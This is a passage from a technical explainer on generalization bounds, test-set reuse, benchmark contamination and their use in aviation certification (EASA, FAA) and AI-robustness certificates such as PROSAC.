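The joint error, λ, remains a problem. The crack example assumes that one cut-off is right for both production lines. If the new line uses a brittle metal that fails at 1.5 millimetres, the algorithm cannot detect this from unlabelled parts and may accept a bad classifier. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this kind can avoid an error term proportional to λ. A certificate from such a test therefore depends on the assumption that some model in the class does well on both sources.

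The efficient algorithms also cover only fairly simple models, such as decision trees and linear classifiers, under particular source distributions. No comparable algorithm exists for a large neural network. Klivans and colleagues show that some classes are efficiently learnable in the ordinary PAC sense but not in this one.

For most systems, the more direct solution is to keep collecting labelled cases while the system is in use. A factory can have someone inspect a few hundred randomly chosen parts each month. The shuttle's developers have a harder job, because after any important change to the yard they would need another 30,000 encounters without a miss. With 100 shuttles running day and night, this would take about four months, and the yard could change again in that time.

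## Choosing models and bounds after seeing the data

A new test of the shuttle takes months, so its developers have a strong reason to reuse the encounters they already have. Suppose they try 50 versions of the classifier on the same 30,000 encounters and keep one that misses nobody. The formula still gives a limit of 0.01%, but its proof assumes that the classifier was fixed before the test, and the developers picked this one because it passed.

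The calculation doesn't show when the bound has failed, because it uses only the error rate, the sample size and δ, and none of these shows how the model was chosen. Suppose the factory tries 1,000 programs on 10,000 test photographs. Each program labels parts by its own arbitrary rule and is wrong about half the time. By luck, the best one will be wrong on only about 48.4% of the test photographs. Adding the usual margin of 1.2 points gives a bound of 49.6%, which is false because the program's true error rate is about 50%. When the factory chooses the best program this way, the bound is false for more than 99% of samples instead of at most 5%.

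### The price of a list

The union bound fixes this, as it does for training-set bounds, if the factory lists all the candidates before seeing any test results.

| Models listed in advance | Margin with 10,000 photographs | Photographs needed for a margin of 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 points | 56,000 |

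The best of the 1,000 arbitrary programs now gets a bound of 50.6%, which holds. The list has to include the models that the factory tried and discarded. For the shuttle's 50 versions, the correct limit is 0.023%, and the developers would need about 69,000 encounters to bring it back to 0.01%.

### Common ways to choose after looking

Tuning is the most common way of choosing a model after seeing the data. Developers use test results to set the learning rate, decide when to stop training or select input features, often without thinking of this as choosing a model.

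Someone can also choose the model class after training. The factory's training-set bound of 10.3% assumed a code, fixed in advance, that describes each classifier in 1,000 bits. An engineer could later design a code that describes the finished classifier in one bit. The formula would then give a bound of 2.6%, and it would add an equally small margin for a classifier that had memorized its photographs.

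If the factory computes five different bounds for one model at δ = 0.05 and reports the lowest, that bound may be false for up to 25% of samples. Using δ = 0.01 for each bound lowers that limit to 5%.

Choosing δ after seeing the data is harder to notice. Suppose the factory's limit is 3%, and a test gives a bound of 3.2% at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.2 the same test gives 2.9%, so the factory quotes that bound instead. A factory willing to raise δ to 0.2 may make a false claim for up to 20% of samples, even if it usually quotes δ = 0.05.

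Choosing a threshold after seeing the data doesn't always widen the margin. Suppose the factory looks at the scores of 10,000 defective test parts before setting the score at which it rejects a part. The proof for a fixed threshold no longer applies, but a 1990 theorem by Pascal Massart gives the same 1.2-point margin on the miss rate for all thresholds at once.

Developers may also retest after a failure. A classifier just above the shuttle's limit has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a miss. If the developers run up to ten such tests, each with fresh encounters, and report only a pass, the chance that they report one rises to 40%. They could instead plan to start with a δ of 0.025 and halve it for each new test, which keeps the total below 0.05. The first test would then need about 37,000 encounters without a miss, and the second about 44,000.

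### When earlier scores shape later models

Counting the models is not enough if each new model depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on machine-learning competitions, where participants submit labels for a test set and see their scores. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote.

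Suppose the factory takes a majority vote among those of its 1,000 arbitrary programs that score above 50% on the 10,000 test photographs. About 500 programs qualify, with an average score of 50.4%. Together they cast about four more right votes than wrong ones on an average test photograph. This small surplus makes the majority right on about 57% of the test photographs, but the majority is still right on only 50% of new ones.

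The factory has tested 1,001 programs, including the vote. Adding the 2.2-point margin to the vote's test error of 43% gives a bound of about 45%, but the true error is 50%. For the bound to be valid, the list must include every vote that could have resulted, one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways the programs could have passed or failed. The margin is then 18.7 points, which gives a valid but useless bound of about 62%. In general, Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain from k submissions on n labels grows like √(k/n). The margin for a list fixed in advance grows only like √(ln k / n).

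This can happen without any intention to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common recipe on data with 10,000 variables, none of them related to the labels. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and a holdout set (test set) of the same size. The recipe kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and let the 500 strongest vote. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Applying the one-model bound to the holdout result would have given an error of no more than about 38%.

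The same team had opened the formal study of this problem a year earlier, with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

### Limiting what a test reveals

The simplest remedy is to use a fresh sample for each decision, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a rule on renewing test sets. When data are scarce, developers can instead limit what they learn from each test. Dwork and colleagues point out that if a test has only N possible results, it can lead to at most N different next models, and the union bound covers all of them.

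Suppose the factory tests up to 20 versions of its classifier, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. It reaches the 20th version only after 19 failures, so there is only one possible 20th version. The same holds for each earlier version, so the full list of possible versions has 20 entries, and the margin is 1.7 points. If the factory instead sees the exact number of mistakes each time, every test has 10,001 possible results. The list becomes enormous, and the margin rises to 9.4 points.

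The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's scoring rule for competitions, also limits feedback by showing participants a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set amount. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about a million test examples. The attack also still works if someone opens a new account for every submission.

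Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Developers may use the training data freely, but only a program has access to the holdout set. When they submit a model, the program compares its average performance on the two sets:

- If the difference is below a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the training figure.
- Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

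Developers therefore learn little about the holdout set unless they overfit. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. In the simulation with unrelated labels, Thresholdout prevented the analyst from overfitting to the holdout set, but the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points.

In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the simulation used weaker settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 1,000 questions to within 4 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 11 million holdout examples, even with a budget of one. Testing 1,000 models fixed in advance would take about 3,300. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use, so Thresholdout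 is less useful as a practical source of certificates than as evidence that reuse can be made safer.

### Priors learned from separate data

Developers can often tighten a PAC-Bayes bound by learning the prior from one part of the data and computing the bound from the rest.

Suppose the factory fixes its prior before seeing any of its 50,000 photographs, and the divergence KL(Q‖P) is 2,000. The margin at δ = 0.05 is then 14.2 points. If the factory instead trains a first network on half of the photographs and centres the prior on it, the divergence might fall to 50 and the margin to 3.4 points, even though only 25,000 photographs remain for the bound. But if the factory centres the prior on the finished network and computes the bound from all 50,000 photographs, the formula gives a margin of about 1 point whether or not the network has learned anything.

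*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applies data-dependent priors to prompts, the written instructions for a language model. The prior is the probability that a language model assigns to a prompt when it follows an introductory text. The paper proves a bound for the case where the introductory text is learned from a subset of the data. Only the remaining examples count towards the sample size in that bound.

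In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had to recognize hate speech in online comments. A search program used 150 to 300 examples to look for the prompt with the lowest bound at δ = 0.1.

| Introductory text | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| Written by hand | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| Learned from earlier prompts | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The handwritten text, which only introduces a prompt for detecting hate speech, gave a better bound than the learned text. The winning prompt was "Is this hate speech?" Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of 46.8% may be too high to be useful.

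The learned text was based on prompts from an earlier search, so its bound is valid only if that search used separate examples. The search program also tested promising prompts on more examples, so the sample size in the formula depended on the results. This seems to call for a further correction.

### How much reuse has mattered in practice

The attacks and simulations show how bad reuse can get. Evidence from 2019 suggests that ordinary reuse had done much less damage.

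In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), two image collections that researchers had been testing models on for almost a decade. They used the original image sources and labelling instructions. Every model they tried did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

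More accurate models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. If reuse had caused these drops, we would expect later models to lose the most, because researchers had more chances to tune them to the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they could not rule out that reuse had lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

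*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to another choice made after seeing data. To match the difficulty of the old images, Recht's team had asked at least ten people whether each candidate image showed the stated object, then selected images with approval rates like those of the old ones. But the candidates were probably worse on average than the ImageNet images, so a candidate's high approval rate was often due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new judges, the average approval rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

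*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoided the need for new images by studying 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle scores participants on a public part of the test set during the competition and on a private part at the end. The split is usually random, so repeated submissions can inflate the public score but not the private one.

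In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was mostly within 2 points and about equally likely to go either way. In the four largest competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions, the scores differed by only about 1 point even among the top 10% of submissions. Five competitions had larger differences, which Roelofs and colleagues mostly attribute to very small test sets or splits that were not random. In one competition, all the test data came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

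One possible explanation is that developers ignore small changes in the score and build only on clear improvements, as if they were using the Ladder. Another is that the models they try are very similar, so they are effectively choosing among fewer models than they tried.

These results are reassuring for anyone comparing image classifiers, but less so for safety limits. Being off by 1 percentage point hardly matters if a classifier is wrong on a fifth of its images, but it is 100 times the shuttle's limit. The results also describe how developers usually behave, and a proof can't rely on that.

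### Test answers in the training data

Contamination, where a model's training data include the test material, is a more serious problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a well-known benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model must change the code to resolve a reported issue, and hidden tests check the result. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed".

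OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on that benchmark. The projects used in the benchmark and their fixes are public, and many developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description word for word. Google's model could do this when given only a task's ID.

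OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. One task required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included information about it from the project's release notes.

Some tests also rejected correct solutions. Of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, about 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a model without inside knowledge would struggle to score above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%.

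The Kaggle results are compatible with the contamination of SWE-bench Verified because Kaggle's participants saw only scores, while the models OpenAI tested had trained on some of the answers. Scores reveal far less than answers do. A score on 10,000 photographs carries at most about 13 bits of information, and a developer who only checks whether a change helped uses about one. The 10,000 labels can carry up to 10,000 bits, and a model that memorizes them can score 100%.

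Even a single model tested once may have memorized the answers, and dividing δ among the models tested does not correct for this. Developers need tasks that were not public when the model was trained, or that stay private.

Contamination can also invalidate training-set bounds that use a pretrained model. The comments in Madras and colleagues' experiment come from a public data set. If Gemini had already trained on them, the prior depended on the examples used to compute the bound, even if the researchers kept their own data separate.

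## How bounds are used in certification documents and policy claims

Aviation regulators have written several of these conditions into their guidance. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which previews the evidence EASA expects from companies that want to use learned components in aviation. Under Objective LM-04, the company should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under Objective LM-14 it should verify them on test data.

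The guidance is not binding, and EASA restricts what can depend on such a bound. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that EASA will at first accept only models trained on labelled examples before installation. The agency will also exclude components at assurance levels A and B, which cover the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. No one yet requires a bound to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

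### EASA's objectives

EASA gets much of the theory right. It explains that the probability in a bound refers to the possible data sets, and it warns that bounds based on a large network's complexity are often too high unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. For now, it suggests computing bounds from a large test set instead. LM-04 is one of fifteen objectives for training and checking a model, and EASA uses the others to address questions that a bound leaves open.

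| Question | What EASA asks for |
|---|---|
| Does the bound apply to the installed model? | an assessment of how pruning, rounding or converting the trained model changes its behaviour |
| Does it limit the error that matters? | an explanation of any difference between the metrics used for the bound and for the final test |
| Could the errors fall on rare inputs? | tests of edge cases and of adverse conditions such as snow and fog |
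| Has anyone reused the test data? | a new test set if changes made after testing have spoiled the old one |

The weak point is EASA's definition of the generalization gap as the difference between the training error and the "expected operational error". In learning theory, the second quantity is the population risk, which equals the error in operation only if the cases met in operation come from the same distribution as the training data. EASA's formula does not include a distribution. EASA describes the data as drawn from the "input space", the set of possible inputs, which does not determine how often each one occurs.

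Suppose a camera system guides aircraft to the runway and misjudges 1% of images in clear weather and 11% in haze. If a tenth of the test images show haze, the average error is 2%, and with 10,000 images the test-set bound is about 3.2%. At an airport where half of the landings are in haze, the error rate is 6%. The bound is correct for the test mix, but it does not limit the operational error at that airport, even though the input space is the same. EASA covers representative data in separate objectives, so a company that follows all of them should notice the problem, but a reader who looks only at LM-04 could miss it.

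EASA also gives the VC formula without its constants or a minimum sample size. With a VC dimension of 1,000,000 and 500,000 training examples, the logarithm of 2n/d is zero, so at δ = 0.05 the formula limits the gap to 0.24 percentage points. But a model from such a class can memorize all 500,000 examples and still be wrong about a quarter of new cases, like the guessing program in the birthday example. With 400,000 examples, the number under the square root is negative. These omissions probably matter little in practice, because EASA recommends test-set bounds for large networks.

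Verifying a bound on test data, as LM-14 requires, can also establish less than it seems to. If the factory reports its training-set bound of 10.3% and then finds an error rate of 2% on 10,000 test photographs, the two figures are compatible, but the test alone supports a tighter bound of 3.2%. A test error above about 11.5% would be more informative, because it would suggest a mistake in the calculation, an unlucky sample or a difference between the training and test data.

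For safety-related uses, EASA wants companies to choose the test set independently of the training data, which it explains as having no data points in common. Under this definition, consecutive video frames of one landing could be divided between the two sets, although they are nearly identical. EASA adds that more critical applications need stricter rules on independence. One such rule could be to keep all images from a flight in the same set.

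Finally, under Objective LM-09, companies measure the model's performance on the test set and feed the result back to the safety assessment. For the shuttle, the hazard calculation needs the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 because the measured rate is zero, which would make the classifier look perfect.

### From joint research to industry practice

The objective came from research by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. EASA called their first report, from 2020, a major step towards "learning assurance", which adapts the usual checks on aviation software to models trained on data.

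The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), includes the condition missing from the definition in the *Concept Paper*. It calls it "an essential prerequisite" for any performance guarantee that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development. The report proposes monitoring the inputs during flight to check this, although such a monitor cannot detect every change, as the example of the factory's new alloy showed. It also corrects a misleading passage in the first report, explaining that the test set should play no part in the repeated cycle of training and validation. Several models can be tested on it only with careful controls, because doing so could invalidate the guarantee.

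EASA then commissioned a two-year study of how companies could meet its harder objectives. The final report, MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), lists "misunderstanding of the generalisation bounds" as a common pitfall. Its example is Jiang and colleagues' finding that some measures based on the size of a network's weights tend to favour networks that generalise worse. A valid bound on a single network still holds despite this finding.

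Two of the consortium's three aviation tasks show how much depends on which quantity is measured. One system detects damage in photographs of aircraft, and its target is to detect "all (most of) the damages (95% accuracy)". The 95% could be the share of damage that the system finds, as the wording suggests. But if it is accuracy over all photographs, and few of them show damage, a program that never reports damage could meet the target.

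Another task is to train a network to reproduce the lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones. The tables are finite, so a company can check the network against every entry and does not need a bound on its average error over the tables.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) extends this exhaustive approach, arguing that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. That is true of correctness on every input. But a test set can still be used to bound average error, as EASA suggests, so the argument is not an objection to LM-04 itself.

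The clearest misreading comes from Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. They say companies typically meet LM-04 through extensive testing and theoretical analysis, "to show the model will not fail under new inputs". No generalization bound can show this, since even a bound of 3.2% allows a model to fail on one new input in 31. The claim is one clause in a broad comparison of European and American rules, and Bezzecchi and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that it is hard to demonstrate performance on data outside the training distribution. But companies like theirs will have to produce this evidence, so the mistake could affect what they think they have demonstrated.

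### The proposed European rules

In November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that companies would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate and ensure that the training, validation and test data "accurately represent" those conditions. The proposal would therefore require the representative data that LM-04's definition of the gap assumes.

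A requirement to use representative data doesn't prove that the data are representative, because samples can't establish that two distributions are close. EASA therefore also wants companies to monitor performance in service. It would not allow certified systems to keep learning during operation. This also keeps the bound applicable, because test results are weak evidence about a model that has changed since the test.

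EASA's public summaries of the proposal emphasize performance and robustness and do not mention generalization bounds. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a four-page overview written for a September conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking how a company verifies that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". This is looser than LM-04, and a company could answer it with a test score and no confidence level. But a short overview for foreign regulators is weak evidence that EASA has dropped the objective, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) still lists quantifiable bounds among EASA's requirements.

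EASA (2026), in *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*, invited comments until August 12 on a proposed Issue 03 of the paper. The new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, where there may be no human present, and to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions.

Reinforcement learning makes the i.i.d. assumption harder to meet. An autopilot's actions determine which situations it encounters next, so sensor readings from one flight are not independent, and a new version of the autopilot will encounter a different mix of situations. A company can still compute a test-set bound if it freezes the autopilot before the test flights and treats each complete flight as one data point, though 10,000 flights are much harder to collect than 10,000 sensor readings.

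The rules will remain unsettled for some time. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Regulators and companies are also waiting for ED-324, an international standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first version in mid-2026, covering only assurance levels C and D. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that by June the target was December.

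### The American approach

The FAA has started from individual applications instead of general objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early application from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because the pilot makes the decision, which puts the function at the low assurance level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions and its training data. The two then agreed on how such evidence could demonstrate compliance.

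The FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses too much on how companies develop a model and too little on evaluating the model they install. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties for which the FAA expects evidence, including expected error, level of confidence and completeness of the data. A test-set bound on the installed model would cover expected error and level of confidence, and avoid the problem of certifying one model and installing another.

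These terms can also be misread. In the list, the level of confidence is an assessment of "how good the model output calculation is", which could mean either the confidence level of a statistical test or the score that a network attaches to a single prediction. The two are unrelated, because a network can attach a score of 99% to a wrong answer.

A complete test set is not necessarily representative. To cover every valid input, a company might take half of its test cases from conditions that occur on only 1% of flights. If the test gives a bound of 3.2% on the error rate, that bound applies only to the test's mix of conditions. The common conditions are about twice as frequent in normal operation as in the test, so the error rate there could be as high as 6.3%, even if the model's error rate in each set of conditions stays the same. The company could avoid this problem by reporting a separate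 bound for each set of conditions, which would also show how the model performs in the rare ones.

### PROSAC's definition of safety

Academic proposals sometimes use stronger language than the regulators do. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for classifiers under attack and states that its guarantees "can be used to satisfy regulatory requirements". The attacker may change each input by up to a fixed amount and choose among a finite set of settings for the attack program, such as the number of steps. A model passes if a calibration sample gives strong enough evidence that its risk is at most α under every setting. A model whose risk exceeds α under any setting passes with probability at most ζ, which plays the same role as δ in a generalization bound.

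The statistics are sound, and adding settings does not make a wrongful pass more likely, because the model must pass under all of them. Suppose α is 5%, ζ is 0.05 and the sample contains 10,000 photographs. With the usual margin of 1.2 points, the model passes if the attack succeeds on at most 3.8% of the photographs under each setting. If the true risk under one setting is above 5%, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing under that setting, however many others are tested. Trying 50 models and keeping one that passes does make a wrongful pass more likely, because only one model needs a lucky result. Feng and colleagues use a search program to look for the most damaging setting, and make the test slightly stricter in case the search misses it.

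Feng and colleagues' term "(α, ζ)-safe" is misleading because it describes a property of the test rather than the model. They call a model (α, ζ)-safe if the test has at most a probability ζ of passing it when its risk is above α. Taken literally, even a classifier that the attack defeats every time is (α, ζ)-safe, because the test will almost certainly reject it.

They also give a looser version, in which the model's risk is below α with probability higher than 1 − ζ. But among models that pass, the share whose risk exceeds α can be much higher than ζ, as it was for the 1,000 shuttle classifiers.

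Feng and colleagues' measure of risk leaves out ordinary mistakes, because it counts a photograph only if the model was right before the attack and wrong after it. If a classifier mislabels 30% of unaltered photographs and the attack succeeds on another 4%, its risk is 4%, and it could pass as safe at α = 5% while being wrong on up to 34% of attacked photographs. A classifier that is always wrong has a risk of zero, since the attack can't turn any right answers into wrong ones. Feng and colleagues note that European rules require an assessment of accuracy as well as resilience, so their certificate could meet only part of the requirement. A company could also compute a separate test-set bound on the ordinary error rate and add the two limits.

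The certificate also covers only one type of attack. Someone with a better attack program might find harmful changes of the same size that the tested program missed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, but readers can easily miss it when a company reports only that its model is "provably safe".

### Certificates for the EU AI Act

Levy and Perl call their certificate an "ex-ante safety guarantee" and argue that it could provide evidence for Articles 9 (risk management) and 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) of the EU AI Act. They point out that neither article specifies what form the evidence should take.

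Like PROSAC, Levy and Perl's method leaves out the errors a system makes on undisturbed inputs. In their example of an emergency braking system, the developer selects images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, adds random disturbances such as glare, and calculates an upper bound on how often the disturbances change the system's answer. Suppose the system misses 2% of pedestrians even in undisturbed images. Those images never enter the calculation, so the certified failure rate could be close to zero despite these misses. Levy and Perl describe the result as an upper bound on the "true failure rate", but it bounds only the failures that the disturbances cause.

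Levy and Perl compare their limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with a probability per disturbed image, so the units do not match. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, a probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow about one failure every 10,000 hours, more than 100,000 times the limit. A single wrong answer will often do no harm, because the next one may be right, but the developer would have to show how wrong answers about images lead to failures to brake. Kaindl and Kramer's method includes such a step.

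Levy and Perl support the method's accuracy by comparing its estimates with exact calculations. In one comparison, it estimated a model's robustness at 94.44%, and the correct figure was 94.61%. That is close enough for many purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the braking system's limit of 10⁻⁹, so the comparison does not show that the method can verify that limit. The braking example describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate.

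They do discuss most of the other limits. For example, they warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that a poorly chosen range of disturbances can produce a certificate that does not reflect the real hazards. They also call for developers to retest a system after any significant update.

Anyone comparing these certificates also has to watch the notation, because the same letters stand for different things.

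| Source | Limit on the error or risk | Allowed chance of a false claim | Meaning of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's *Concept Paper* | ε | δ | the largest allowed generalization gap |
| Feng and colleagues | α | ζ | the largest change an attacker can make |
| Levy and Perl | δ | α | the range of disturbances |

In Levy and Perl's notation, a certificate with δ = 10⁻⁹ would therefore be a very strong claim about failures, whereas in EASA's notation it would mean only that the company had accepted a somewhat wider margin.

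The laws make few claims that could be misread this way, because they rarely contain numbers. Levy and Perl find that no major framework for regulating AI specifies an acceptable failure rate, and that current standards mostly prescribe procedures. They propose that a regulator choose the rate before anyone tests the system. This would prevent a company from picking a limit that its system has already met in testing. It would also separate the question of how often a system fails from the question of how often the people exposed to it should have to accept failure, which calling a system "safe" conflates.
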